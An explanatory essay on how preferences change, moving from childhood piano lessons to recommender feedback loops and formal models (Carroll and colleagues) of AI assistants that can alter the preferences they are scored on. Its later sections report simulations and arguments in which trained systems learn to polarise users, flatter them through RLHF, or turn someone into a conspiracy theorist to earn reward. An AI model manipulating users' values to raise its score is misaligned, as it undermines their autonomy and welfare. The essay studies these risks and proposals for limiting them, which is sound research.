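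Nobody can measure units of appreciation separately from what people do, so the hours Hannah spends at the piano are consistent with either a growing taste or a growing skill. Gene Callahan complained in Mises Daily in 2001 that Stigler and Becker had defined changes of taste out of existence. Stigler and Becker admit that their thesis can't be proved directly, and defend it as a useful way to explain behaviour. That may be a good enough reason to use it to predict ticket sales, but it is a weaker reason to believe that an eight-year-old who would rather be outside already has a strong preference for appreciating Schubert.

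The description also leaves out what happened to Paul, who kept his skill at looking at paintings but stopped thinking that art mattered. His new view of what matters makes his two lives hard to compare. The model also can't be used to judge whether Schubert is worth the effort. A slot-machine enthusiast might get more out of each hour as he learns the machines, and this would count as a growing skill too. When Stigler and Becker explain why educated people listen to more "good" music, they define it as music that educated people like.

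### A taste that suits the person

A different explanation comes from Connie Rosati's idea that what is good for a person has to suit her. Suppose Hannah has a brother, Tom, who had the same teacher for the same eight years. He plays competently, but only when somebody asks him to. The music was equally good and neither asked for lessons, but only Hannah took to it. She has a good ear, likes working alone and used to pick out tunes before anyone taught her to read music, so her teacher was developing something that was already there.

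This fits how people usually judge teachers. A good teacher notices that Tom becomes animated when he mends his bicycle and suggests to his parents that he stop taking lessons.

It is hard to say what a child's taste is supposed to suit, though, because an eight-year-old's character is still forming and lessons help to form it. If lessons made Hannah patient and happy to work alone, her love of the piano suits her partly because learning it gave her those traits. A thorough enough upbringing could make almost any taste suit a child. One could consider only what the lessons didn't produce, such as her hearing or what she did before anyone rewarded her for it. This helps with Hannah and Tom, but nearly everyone is born with some liking for sugar and novelty, and a product that exploits this fits its customers very well, even if it is bad for them. So fit seems to explain why a good thing benefits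 one child more than another, but not what makes it good.

### A child can't consent

Hannah couldn't have given informed consent to her lessons at eight, because she didn't yet know what it was like to love music. Her parents couldn't avoid influencing her, since leaving her in front of the television would have shaped her tastes too. Parents in this position often say that their child will thank them one day, and Hannah does thank hers.

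But she would probably have thanked her parents for almost any upbringing. If they had raised her to love chess or deer hunting, she would very likely be glad of that instead and feel a little sorry for children who missed out. A girl whose parents raise her to serve her future husband may be grateful to them too. If later approval were enough to justify an upbringing, it would justify nearly every upbringing that succeeds in passing on its values. The same problem arises with any other influence that people would approve of afterward, however it had shaped them.

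Approval has some value as evidence because some people withhold it. Plenty of adults still resent the hours they spent at the piano, and their resentment is stronger evidence than Hannah's gratitude because they feel it despite an upbringing that encouraged the opposite. Her gratitude would be stronger evidence if she had spent a few years without music and then come back to it.

Parents can try to rely less on their child's future thanks. They might choose lessons that will be useful to her even if she ends up not liking music, let her meet people who live differently, and allow her to stop. Hannah could have given up the piano at twelve and lost little else, but a girl who leaves a strict religious community may lose her family and find that she has no qualifications. Judging an upbringing this way doesn't require ranking Schubert above football, although it does assume that having other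 options is good for a child.

It can also conflict with teaching a child to love anything difficult. Children who become very good at the violin often start before they are old enough to choose it, and they practise when they could be finding out what else they like. Hannah would have quit in the second week if her parents had let her.

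## Recommender systems that shift users' tastes

Hannah's piano teacher picked Schubert because she thought he was worth hearing. A recommender system also chooses what someone hears or watches next, but usually by predicting how that person will respond. When Galbraith described the dependence effect, advertisers mostly sent everyone the same message, but a platform records what each user does after every offer and can use that record to adjust the next one.

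### How the feedback loop works

*Recommended Selves* (Brown, 2025) summarises how a typical social media feed is built. Software first removes posts that break the platform's rules. It then narrows the rest, potentially millions, to about 500 that might interest the user, and scores each one by how engaging the user is likely to find it. A last step reorders the list, for instance so that one creator doesn't fill it. A simplified version of the score gives a weight of 1 to the chance of a like, 3 to that of a comment, 10 to that of a share and 4 to the expected viewing time. The score drops if the post looks like clickbait, low-quality news or the work of a fake account.

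Suppose the software predicts a 20 percent chance that Dana will like a video about baking bread, a 5 percent chance of a comment, a 2 percent chance of a share, and half a minute of viewing. If a like counts for 1 point, a comment for 3, a share for 10 and each minute for 4, the video scores 0.2 + 0.15 + 0.2 + 2, or 2.55. A video about owls scores 1.3, so the platform shows Dana the bread video first. It then records what Dana does and trains the software on it, which changes the next prediction.

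This loop can preserve a mistake. Suppose the software correctly estimates that Dana would finish 40 percent of baking videos, but estimates 20 percent for owl videos when the true figure is 60. It will keep showing her baking videos. She will finish 40 percent of them, so the predictions will look accurate, and she will see so few owl videos that the software will have little data to correct its estimate for them.

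The score also doesn't measure changes in Dana herself. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) point out in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* that a system could completely overwrite a user's preferences and still do well on standard measures, as long as the user stayed engaged.

### Four explanations for the same clicks

Suppose Dana watches two owl videos a week in January and twenty a week in June. The increase could have several causes. She may always have liked owls but not known that such videos existed, or the software may have become better at predicting what she likes. The app may now put an owl video at the top of the screen and play it automatically, and she would watch just as many baking videos if those were on top. She may also have formed a habit of opening the app on the bus, and keep doing it on days when she would rather read. Or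 her taste may have changed, so that she now cares about owls in a way she didn't in January.

The platform's log shows the same twenty views in all four cases, but an experiment can separate some of them. If the platform shuffled Dana's feed, an effect of visibility would vanish almost at once, while a habit would probably fade over some weeks. If she had learned about owl videos or come to love them, she might search for them. It is hardest to tell a new taste from an old one that she has only now had the chance to satisfy. Stigler and Becker's account of music shows how far an economist can go in describing a new taste as an old one.

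These explanations have very different implications for her welfare. If she has better information, she is getting more of what she already wanted, which is a benefit on nearly any preference theory. If she watches owl videos because they are more visible, her viewing is weak evidence that she prefers owls to anything else. If she watches out of habit, she may be going against her own judgement about how to spend the bus ride. Her preference for owl videos is induced only if her taste has changed.

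### Simulations of what a system could learn

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, noted that software can score better at predicting clicks either by improving its predictions or by changing its users until they are easier to predict. They simulated a news feed, built so that recommendations changed users' interests, and compared training methods. One method trained several recommenders at once and regularly replaced the worst performers with copies of the best. This made users' interests drift earlier, faster and further, although the measure of success was unchanged.

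Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, trained a recommender with reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible over time. The recommender showed 30 political posts to each of five simulated users and earned a reward for clicks. The researchers programmed the users to become more partisan when they saw posts from the other side. With left-wing users, the recommender learned to use the first few posts to find out their views, then show them mostly right-wing posts, which they rarely clicked, and then switch to left-wing posts.

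Showing right-wing posts to a left-leaning user could increase her total clicks by making her more likely to click left-wing posts later. One simulated user starts out clicking 40 percent of left-wing posts and 10 percent of right-wing ones, so she would click 12 of 30 left-wing posts. If ten right-wing posts were enough to raise her rate for left-wing posts to 75 percent, the highest the simulation allowed, she would click one of those ten and 15 of the next 20 left-wing posts, for a total of 16. But a crude policy that wasn't designed to polarise users got about as many clicks in the simulation, and training still repeatedly produced the polarising one.

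In Carroll and colleagues' simulation, even a recommender that aimed only at immediate engagement shifted users' preferences, though less than one that planned ahead. They wrote in 2022 that nobody had yet measured how much manipulative influence on preferences occurs in practice.

The simulations show what a system could learn to do if people responded as the programmers assumed. They don't show that deployed systems do it, and Kasirzadeh and Evans acknowledge that theirs adds little to an understanding of real platforms. (An AI assistant that can change the preferences it is scored on has a similar incentive, which later researchers have modelled formally.)

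### Changing what Netflix users see

In *The Value of Personalized Recommendations*, Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues (2026) report an experiment on eight groups of about a million Netflix users each. For five weeks, they made one category of title, such as films or unscripted shows, more prominent in each group, which made other titles less prominent. By comparing these groups with users whose recommendations stayed the same, they could see whether people who saw less of a title watched something else or nothing.

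They used the results to test a statistical model of viewing, which they had fitted to 35 days of data from about two million American users. The model predicted the experimental switching fairly well, with a correlation of 0.86. Using the model, they estimated that replacing Netflix's system with random recommendations would lower engagement (the chance that a user watches anything on a given day) by 16 percent. Recommending the most popular titles to everyone would lower it by 12 percent, and a personalised method that was standard around 2015 by 4 percent.

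These three figures are the model's estimates, since nobody gave millions of people random recommendations. Zielnicki and colleagues think the estimates are probably too low, because users would come to trust a worse system less. Five of the six researchers worked at Netflix and the sixth was a paid contractor, though a company has no obvious reason to understate what its software achieves. Even so, the model implies that most viewing would continue if the recommendations were random.

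According to the model, the visibility a recommendation gives a title roughly triples the chance that an average user watches it. But people who get a recommendation are much more likely to watch the title than an average user who doesn't get one, and visibility explains only about 7 percent of that gap. About 51 percent arises because the system picks people who would have been more likely to watch anyway, and 42 percent because those people respond more strongly to a recommendation.

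The experiment identifies the combined effect of visibility and some information. A prominent place on the home page makes people aware of a title and also suggests that they will like it, and the model treats both as a single boost. The model isn't designed to find changes in taste. It lets a user's estimated preferences change with what they have watched, but Zielnicki and colleagues were more interested in tracking these changes than in working out whether watching had caused them. They also decline to say how much the recommendations benefit users.

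### A bedtime reminder that kept people up

*Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) describes an experiment on one of China's largest short-video platforms that makes the loop easier to see. In spring 2022, the platform asked 28 celebrities to record videos telling viewers that it was late and they should go to sleep. For about a week, it gave these videos a higher score between one and five in the morning for a random tenth of its users. It removed the extra score once a user had received one reminder.

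Luo and colleagues compared 100,000 of these users with 100,000 others. About 18 percent of the first group got a reminder, against 2 percent of the second. During the campaign, the first group spent 14.75 percent more time on the app at night and 2.18 percent more overall. Eight weeks after the campaign ended, their night-time use was still 3.6 percent higher.

Luo and colleagues think the platform had been underestimating how much some users liked celebrity videos and related material. As with Dana's owls, the software rarely showed these users any, so it had little data on their interest. The reminders worked as an accidental test, and the software adjusted the feed to the results. Over the following eight weeks, games rose from about 3.92 to 4.07 percent of the videos it recommended, while books fell slightly. Topics gained more if they had tended to appear alongside celebrity videos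 before the campaign. Time spent on live streams, which are outside the short-video feed, didn't change.

On this reading, the experiment shows the effect of better information, but the software was learning about the users. This explains the change in topics well, but the late nights less well. Luo and colleagues argue that a habit would have made people repeat their old viewing patterns, but a week of staying up could make the next late night more likely whatever was on the screen. Users also became more likely to watch what the feed offered in almost every category, whether or not it was related to celebrities. The software may have been choosing better videos within each category, as Luo and colleagues suggest, or users may have become less choosy.

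The size of the effect is also a reason for some caution. Among people who saw a reminder only because of the campaign, night-time use rose by an estimated 93 percent, which is a lot for one video of under thirty seconds. Nobody directly measured what these users liked beforehand. If the software was correcting a mistake, its recommendations of celebrity videos should have changed most for users whose interest in them it could not yet estimate precisely. The estimates differ in that direction, but the differences between groups of users are not statistically significant.

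Even if the feed did come closer to what people already liked, it is hard to say that they were better off. Someone can prefer celebrity videos to cookery videos and still prefer sleep to both. The software collects a lot of data on how people rank videos, but very little on how they rank watching videos against other things they could be doing.

### Habit and self-control

People's own plans for their time provide some evidence on that second question. In *Digital Addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2021) recruited about 2,000 American adults and recorded their use of Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. They offered a random group $2.50 for each hour they cut from this use over three weeks. The group cut 56 minutes a day, or 39 percent. After the payments stopped, the group still used the apps for 19 minutes a day less than the other participants in the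 first three weeks, and 12 minutes less in the next three.

Habit would produce this kind of gradual return, whereas a change that came only from the money would have ended when the payments did. Some people may have spent the three weeks reading and learned that they enjoyed it. Allcott, Gentzkow and Song accept in *Digital addiction* (2026), a later brief about the same experiment, that habit formation can reflect learning and needn't make anyone worse off.

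A second part of the experiment shows why they still think there is a problem. They gave a random group a tool for setting daily limits on each app, which in most cases users couldn't override at once. Nobody had to use it, but 78 percent set limits that restricted their use and kept them to the end. Their use fell by 22 minutes a day, and people were willing to give up $4.20 on average to keep the tool for three weeks. If all these users had simply come to prefer spending their time on Instagram, it would be odd for them to pay for a tool that locked them out of it.

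Allcott and colleagues used both results to estimate that people would spend 31 percent less time on the apps, or 48 minutes a day, if they had no self-control problems. The estimate depends on assumptions about how habits build up and fade. The participants also weren't typical of American adults, and they took part in 2020, before short video had spread to most platforms. About 42 percent of them didn't want to change how much they used their phones. People can overuse an app and still be much better off with it than without it. The estimated loss from overuse is about $20 billion a year for all American users, while estimates of what users gain from a single large platform run from $50 billion to over $300 billion.

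The experiment identifies habit and weak self-control, but it can't show what recommendations contribute to either, because the researchers didn't change the feeds. People might have spent some of the same hours on the apps even if the feeds had listed posts in chronological order.

None of these experiments shows that a feed changed what people value. One experiment, on political opinions, came closer. Naijia Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, built a video site that resembled YouTube and slanted its recommendations politically for some participants. They found only limited effects on participants' policy views. The exposure was short, and people may hold policy views more firmly than tastes in videos, so a slower effect on tastes remains possible. The evidence that feeds change what people watch is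 currently much stronger than the evidence that they change what people like.

### Choice, preference and welfare

Khosrowi and Beck find no coherent account of choice, preference and welfare in research on recommender systems. They start from researchers' usual description, in which a recommender estimates what users prefer and then finds good items for them. This description implies that users do better when they get what they prefer, which is a claim about welfare. The field has no theory of which preferences matter for welfare and relies instead on old economic ideas that behavioural science and philosophy have since undermined. Khosrowi and Beck therefore question whether recommenders use any genuine information about welfare-relevant preferences.

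An extra half-hour of viewing counts as success in the Netflix model and as a sign of better matching in the Chinese study. Allcott and colleagues would count part of it as a loss, because people would not have chosen that part in advance. Each interpretation can be reasonable, but the viewing data don't show which is right.

*Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior* avoids the difficulty by simulating 250 people and giving each a "true preference vector", a fixed set of numbers for things like how much they value their time. The best possible recommender is then the one that has these numbers. Real users have no such known set, and if the feed changes their tastes, there may be more than one set to choose from. Rosenfeld and Xu (2025), in *Machine Learning Should Maximize Welfare*, want researchers to aim openly at social welfare, since nobody has shown why accurate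 prediction should improve people's lives. That seems right, but researchers would still have to decide what counts as welfare.

Designers could reply that they don't need a full theory of welfare to improve a feed. They can treat clicks as evidence, as Hausman treats preferences in general, and look for other evidence where clicks are unreliable, most simply by asking people. *Recognising the importance of preference change* (Franklin, Ashton and colleagues, 2022) reports that companies have largely given up using people's ratings because ratings predict behaviour less well. But that is a bad reason to ignore ratings if the worry is that behaviour is a poor guide to what people want. Brown argues that feeds built on behaviour frustrate people's desires about their own desires, such as Dana's wish to be less interested in her phone, and recommends giving users controls and explanations. The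 popularity of Allcott and colleagues' time limits suggests that many people would use such controls, at least if somebody helped set them up.

*Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (2022) points out that even letting users vote on how a system should work leaves its designers with moral choices, because somebody has to decide what users vote on.

Carroll and colleagues propose a way to limit changes in taste that doesn't require designers to know which tastes are good. They estimate how a user's preferences would have developed if she had seen randomly chosen items, and penalise the recommender for moving her far from that path. Suppose Dana values an owl video at 8 after six months of using the recommender, but would have valued it at 3 after six months of random videos. The difference of 5 counts against the recommender. In their simulation, a recommender trained with this penalty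 caused much smaller shifts and still kept users engaged.

Comparing users' tastes with those they would develop under a random feed is a sensible way to detect a change, but a random feed shapes tastes too, so it isn't a neutral baseline. The check would also count against a music service that led someone to Schubert. Carroll and colleagues accept that their method will penalise some harmless changes, and they treat large shifts mainly as a reason to investigate further.

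Dana's own view of the change could help at that point. Franklin and colleagues note that people have preferences about how their preferences form. Dana might be glad that she learned to love owls if she had set the feed to broaden her interests, but resent it if the company had tuned the feed to keep her scrolling. The company could ask her in January what she would like to be watching by the summer, and ask again in June. If the answers differ, it could show her both, though she would be judging them by her June tastes.

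## An AI assistant that can change the preferences it is scored on

If Dana gives different answers in January and June, somebody has to decide which answer the feed should follow. Developers of AI assistants face the same choice. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes Alice, a woman with health problems who tells her assistant to refuse if she ever asks for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to forget that and help her order fast food.

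Alice meant her first instruction to bind her later self, as Ulysses did when he had himself tied to the mast, and it is debatable whether the assistant should now release her from it. But if its developers trained it to maximise her eventual satisfaction, it might learn that soothing her worries about her health works better than encouraging her to eat well. Alice would then eat badly and feel fine about it, an outcome that would have horrified her when she gave the first instruction.

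### The parts of the model

Developers usually train a system to maximise a fixed reward function. In Carroll and colleagues' model, the reward function describes how a person evaluates what the system does, and the system's actions can change that function.

The model has five parts. *S* is the set of outside situations, such as what Alice has in her fridge. Θ (theta) is the set of states of mind she could be in, and *A* is the set of actions the system can take. *T* gives the probability of each next situation and state of mind, given the present ones and the system's action. Each state of mind θ also has its own reward function. When the outside situation stays the same, we can write this as R(θ, a), the score that a person in state of mind θ gives to action a.

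The same action can therefore get different scores from different states of mind, including ones the person isn't in. Alice can say today how she would want the assistant to treat her on a day when she craves a burger.

A state of mind includes anything that affects the person's evaluations, such as beliefs, moods and preferences. Carroll and colleagues define the reward function as whatever the best available learning technique would infer about how the person currently evaluates things. The scores are therefore evidence of what she would approve of or choose, and may not show how well her life is going.

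### Bob becomes a conspiracy theorist

In the main example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories, which turns him into a conspiracy theorist, or do nothing, which leaves him with his original outlook or returns him to it. He scores the two actions like this:

| | Do nothing | Show conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| Bob with his original outlook | 10 | −100 |
| Bob as a conspiracy theorist | −100 | 100 |

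Suppose the system's total is the sum of the scores Bob gives at each step, using the outlook he has when the step begins. The first conspiracy theory scores −100, because Bob doesn't want to see it. By the second step his outlook has changed, so each later one scores 100. Over n steps, influencing him earns −100 + 100(n − 1), while leaving him alone earns 10n. Leaving him alone scores higher over two steps, by 20 to 0, but influencing him scores higher over three, by 100 to 30, and over ten, by 800 to 100.

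By Bob's original standards, three steps of conspiracy theories are worth −300 in total and three steps of nothing are worth 30. By his later standards, the first is worth 300 and the second −300. No policy (a rule for choosing actions) is best by both sets of scores. Carroll and colleagues call such cases normatively ambiguous.

Bob changes his outlook after a single step, which is unrealistic, but short conversations can change people's evaluations. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) reports an experiment with one condition meant to make people's moral judgements stricter and another to make them more lenient. The shifts were still there 14 days later. This supports the assumption that an assistant can change how its user evaluates things, but the researchers chose the direction of the change, so it doesn't show that training would lead an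 assistant to do so.

Someone who accepts a summative theory of welfare might say that Bob is better off as a conspiracy theorist, just as Parfit's addict is better off with the drug. Carroll and colleagues answer that this requires adding up scores over time and comparing them between two versions of Bob, and philosophers dispute both. One could let the original Bob object more strongly the longer the plan lasts, so that influencing him never raises the total score. But then the later Bob could raise his scores in reply, and neither would have a reason to stop escalating.

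They also give an example in which a person would rather be left alone both before and after being influenced, but the system influences her anyway. At first she scores doing nothing at 5 and influence at 0. Once the system has influenced her, she scores them at 25 and 20. Over three steps, doing nothing totals only 15, while influencing her twice and then stopping totals 0 + 20 + 25, or 45. The system gains because its influence makes her score both options higher. A hedonist might approve if she also felt better, but she may only be scoring more generously.

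### Eight ways of choosing whose scores count

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives a system could have when preferences change. A second case, which they adapt from Parfit, concerns Derek, whose greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it wouldn't make him happy. He isn't pursuing it, but his assistant could motivate him to. Once he lives as a poet, he dislikes it.

In the table, θ₀ is the person's outlook at the start, θₜ is their outlook at step t, and θₙ is their outlook at the end. Bob starts with his original outlook, and the plan lasts at least three steps.

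| Objective | Outlook that scores step t | Best plan for Bob | Best plan for Derek |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | The current one, θₜ | Influence him | Do nothing |
| Final | The last one, θₙ | Influence him | Push him, then stop at the last step |
| Initial | The first one, θ₀ | Do nothing | Push him |
| Natural-shift | The one he would have had at step t if the system had done nothing | Do nothing | Push him |
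| Constrained | The current one, but the system may not alter how his outlook develops | Do nothing | Do nothing |
| Myopic | The current one, looking only one step ahead | Do nothing | Push him |
| Privileged | One that the designers choose, θ* | Depends on the choice | Depends on the choice |
| Unambiguously desirable | Every outlook he could reach, each compared with doing nothing | Do nothing | Do nothing |

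The real-time objective resembles the objective of recommender systems that learn to maximize clicks over time. It protects Derek, who would be unhappy at every step as a poet, but it creates an incentive for influence, as feed simulations had already suggested. Carroll and colleagues say an objective has this incentive if every best-scoring policy changes how the person's reward function develops, compared with doing nothing.

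The motive for the final objective is sensible, since people often judge better in hindsight. But the objective scores every step by the person's last preferences, however those came about. Influencing Bob raises the score from the first step, because he will look back on that step as a conspiracy theorist and give it 100. The best plan for Derek is to push him into poetry and stop at the last step, so that he goes back to longing for the life he disliked while he had it.

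Carroll and colleagues compare this objective to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common way of training chatbots. People judge finished answers, and developers train the chatbot to give answers that people would rate highly. By the time someone rates an answer, their judgement may already have been swayed by flattery or omissions in it. The comparison is loose, and they also list RLHF under the myopic objective, because a "step" could mean each small piece of text or each whole reply. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) examines how people's judgements can bias the learned reward and make the trained chatbot agree with users too readily.

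Even collecting these judgements can change them. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025), researchers trained people to judge the way a particular mathematical model assumes. The preferences people then expressed in the same kind of task moved towards that model. The paper recommends this training to improve alignment, which is reasonable if it only helps people express what they already want. If it changes what they want, the system will seem to fit them better partly because its developers have changed their preferences.

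A system that follows the initial objective can still have a reason to influence people's preferences, even though their later opinions don't affect its score. If Bob is a conspiracy theorist when the system learns his preferences, it will keep him one, and will pull him back if he starts to lose interest. Asking him again each year won't necessarily help, because he will say he wants more of the same. Derek's case shows that serving someone's first outlook can also change that outlook. The assistant makes him a poet because he wanted to be one, and keeps him one after he has stopped wanting it. Terlazzo's deaf teacher, for whom different things were best at twenty-five and at forty, is a reason to doubt that we should always go by someone's first outlook, or always by their last.

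The natural-shift objective avoids some of this lock-in by letting the standard develop as it would have without the system. It still pushes Derek into poetry, because he would have kept longing for it without interference. It also gives no credit for helping people improve on what they would have become. The stricter constrained objective rules out any plan that alters how the person's outlook develops. In most of the examples, the only option left is to do nothing. Under this rule, a piano teacher could give Hannah lessons only if they made no difference to what she liked.

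The myopic objective also pushes Derek, because it counts only a single step and so leaves out his later unhappiness. It would also keep feeding Bob conspiracy theories if he already believed them. The privileged objective works well if the designers pick the right outlook, but it gives them no way to recognise which one is right. Some proposals use the preferences a person would have if she knew more and thought more clearly. Nobody can put her in that state to find out what those preferences are, and a system serving that outlook could still move her away from it, as happens with Derek.

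The last objective is Carroll and colleagues' own proposal. A policy is unambiguously desirable if the person would rate it at least as highly as doing nothing, whichever outlook they could come to have. Among such policies, the system must pick one that can't be made better by one outlook without becoming worse by another. In their example, Taylor is stuck between becoming a cook and becoming a teacher. Taylor as a cook and Taylor as a teacher would disagree about which career is better, but both would think being stuck is worst, as Taylor does now. The assistant may therefore encourage either career.

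Most cases are harder than this one. Suppose the system could also show Bob a programme about how conspiracy theories spread. Bob scores it at 20, better than the 10 he gives to doing nothing, and watching it wouldn't change his outlook. If he became a conspiracy theorist, he would score it at −150, worse than his −100 for doing nothing. The rule therefore forbids the programme because he would object as a conspiracy theorist, even though he will never become one unless the system changes him. Under Pettigrew's narrower proposal for nudges, which Carroll and colleagues see themselves as generalising, the test is whether the person would approve both before and after. That would allow the programme, but it would still rule out Hannah's lessons, which she didn't want at eight.

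### Planning further ahead, or less far

Influence often takes time to increase a system's reward, so limiting how far ahead the system plans can remove some of the incentives to influence people. A system that plans only five steps ahead can't learn a form of influence that takes ten, and one that plans two steps ahead doesn't try to influence Bob.

Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for the real-time objective. Suppose a person can change from one outlook to another but never change back. If the best possible long-run average score is higher after the change than without it, a system that plans far enough ahead will always bring the change about. This holds even if the change lowers the score a great deal at first, because a fixed loss matters less as the plan gets longer.

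A system that plans only a short way ahead can fail to account for the later harm its influence does. Suppose a reader scores ordinary news at 10 and a misleading headline at 12, but afterwards trusts the site less and scores its next news item at 5. A system that plans one step ahead picks the misleading headline. One that plans two steps ahead starts with news, because 12 + 5 is less than 10 + 10. YouTube explored longer planning partly to avoid such clickbait. But if the run has a known end, the highest-scoring plan still uses clickbait on the last step, because there are no later scores to lower. Planning further ahead may also let a system discover slower forms of influence, such as making people addicted.

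There may not even be a single turning point. In another of Carroll and colleagues' examples, the system has to commit at the start to either doing nothing or influence. Doing nothing gives a reward of 1 at every step. Influence gives −10 at each of the first two steps, then 9, 8, 7 and so on, eventually falling below zero.

| Steps planned | Total from influence | Total from doing nothing |
|---|---|---|
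| 5 | 4 | 5 |
| 6 | 10 | 6 |
| 15 | 19 | 15 |
| 16 | 15 | 16 |

Here, influencing preferences raises the assistant's score only if its plan is 6 to 15 steps long. Lengthening the plan from 5 steps to 10 would therefore introduce the problem, but lengthening it from 10 to 20 would remove it.

It can also be hard to tell how far ahead a system effectively plans. In 2016, YouTube chose each video by predicting how long the user's whole session would last. The system planned only one step ahead, but its predictions depended on what usually happened later in the session. Carroll and colleagues argue that such a system should end up choosing as a long-term planner would if its predictions are accurate enough and the company keeps retraining it on the sessions it produces.

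### The same numbers for help and manipulation

Diana is lying on the couch, tired and scrolling on her phone. An AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise or leave her alone. While she is tired, she scores a nudge at −100 and being left alone at 10. If the trainer nudges her, she gains energy and then scores nudges at 100 and being left alone at −100.

These numbers are the same as Bob's, and the actions have the same effects, so the two cases are mathematically identical. Many people would still say that the system should leave Bob alone and that the trainer should nudge Diana. If they are right, no rule based only on the scores and how they change can give the right answer in both cases, so replacing one of the eight objectives with another of the same kind wouldn't help.

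One could object that the model leaves out important differences between the two cases. Bob probably comes to believe things that are false, while Diana only becomes less tired. She may also have signed up for the trainer because she knows what she is like in the evenings. Carroll and colleagues accept that a fuller description could distinguish the cases, but doubt that designers can collect all the relevant facts for a system that deals with everything from hobbies to politics. They also note that their model can't directly represent preferences about changing from one outlook to another.

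The objection seems right, and earlier cases suggest two tests to add. Under an informed-preference theory, we can discount Bob's later scores if they rest on false beliefs, just as we can discount the preference of the fox who wrongly thinks the grapes are sour. Colburn's test is whether the person could keep the new preference after learning what caused it. Diana can happily say that she enjoys running because an app kept pestering her, but Bob might struggle to stay confident in his new preference if he learned that the system had chosen his reading to raise its score. Neither test would help much with a harmless-looking change of taste in someone who knows exactly how the system works.

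*Who's in Charge?* (2026) sets out criteria for making this kind of distinction in real conversations with AI systems. A change counts as genuine moral learning if the user reflects on the AI's view, integrates it thoughtfully and feels that the result represents her own values. Correcting a factual mistake that her values rested on doesn't count as distortion either. These criteria should catch many cases of pressure and regret, but an assistant that had thoroughly influenced a user would also leave her feeling that her new values were her own.

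### What counts as doing nothing

Several of these ideas compare the system with a baseline system that does nothing. That baseline is easy to imagine with Bob, but harder when someone asks a chatbot whether to leave her husband, because silence or a list of things to consider might influence her too. In their clickbait example, Carroll and colleagues treat showing ordinary news as doing nothing, and they admit this is somewhat arbitrary. They think designers should be especially cautious about influence where the baseline is hard to define.

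Doing nothing also leaves everyone else's influence in place. Suppose a friend is gradually drawing Bob into conspiracy theories. Bob's natural development then ends with him believing them, and an assistant that helped him check the friend's claims would alter that development. The constrained objective would forbid this help, although Bob might be grateful for it.

Helping someone who already believes conspiracy theories raises the same problem. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, cite a 2024 study in which short conversations with an AI system reduced deeply held conspiracy beliefs by 20 percent on average, for at least two months. If the participants had scored these conversations the way Bob would as a conspiracy theorist, the initial objective would have ruled the conversations out. The rule about unambiguous desirability would also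 have ruled them out if the believers preferred to be left alone. A baseline of inaction therefore helps detect influence, but it doesn't show whether the influence is bad.

### Norms for an assistant

Some of the same researchers have proposed giving up preferences as the target. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Tan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue that preferences are too changeable and too dependent on context to guide a general-purpose assistant. They propose that it instead meet the standards of a good assistant, and that a system with a narrower job meet the standards of that job. The people a system affects, they say, should negotiate and agree on its standards.

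This distinguishes Bob's case from Diana's quite easily, because encouraging reluctant clients is part of a trainer's job and recruiting conspiracy theorists isn't part of a news service's. People only have to decide what Diana can reasonably expect from a trainer, not which version of her is the real one. In Alice's case, people could agree that an assistant may accept her new instruction but should first remind her of the old one.

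*HumanAgencyBench* (2025) shows how developers might test such norms. An assistant loses five points for directly pressuring a user to change or abandon a value she has stated, and three for subtler tactics, such as raising counterarguments she didn't ask for. A separate part of the benchmark deducts ten points for treating a user's false statement as fact and seven for saying nothing about the error. Under this scoring, the assistant should correct Bob's factual errors without trying to change his values.

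That is a workable rule for many conversations, though conspiracy theories tend to mix facts with values. It also protects whatever value the user states. If the wife in Hill's example told an assistant that a woman's role is to serve her family, the assistant would lose points for gently asking whether she had ever wanted anything else. Her case also shows that a role can be unfair even when its standards are clear and everyone around her accepts them. Negotiation could correct this, but the people negotiating may have adapted too. Robeyns made a similar point about groups that choose which capabilities matter and leave out things they think they can't attain.

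### Governing how preferences develop

In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran keep a formal model but add constraints on how a system may change people. The system estimates the user's true well-being and tries to improve it, and designers rule out policies that break the constraints. Kanwal and Tran track beliefs and preferences separately, whereas Carroll and colleagues combine them into a single mental state.

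They propose five constraints. A system shouldn't increase conflict between a person's layers of preference, which run from passing urges to lasting values. The person should still endorse what happened at the end. There are limits on how much the system may shift her preferences in total, and how fast. It mustn't increase factual errors in beliefs that shape what she wants. And when it is unsure what she wants, it should keep her options open.

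These constraints distinguish Diana's case from Bob's. The system can make Bob a conspiracy theorist only by making his beliefs less accurate, which the fourth constraint forbids. Nudging Diana to exercise needn't mislead her, and if she values her health, it may reduce the conflict between her plans and her urge to stay on the couch. The endorsement constraint alone wouldn't distinguish the two cases, since both Diana and Bob would approve afterwards.

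The limit on total change depends on what the system is compared with, and Kanwal and Tran don't insist on comparing it with inaction. Educational software, for example, might be compared with a human tutor. Suppose a child's interest in maths would rise from 2 to 7 after six months with an app, rise to 6 with a tutor, and stay at 2 with no teaching. The app has then shifted her interest by 5 compared with no teaching, but by only 1 compared with a tutor. Kanwal and Tran also concede that a baseline of no intervention isn't enough where people's existing preferences are connected with addiction, discrimination or violence.

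Kanwal and Tran object that inaction always satisfies Carroll and colleagues' last objective. This is slightly overstated, since the objective rejects inaction in Taylor's case, but they are right that it would often recommend doing nothing. Their own approach allows more action but leaves more for designers to decide. They suggest several ways to measure conflict between layers but don't choose between them or say how large the limits should be. The "true well-being" that the system estimates includes both satisfied preferences and objective flourishing, and they don't say how to weigh the two. Designers therefore still need a theory of welfare before the system can use its estimate.

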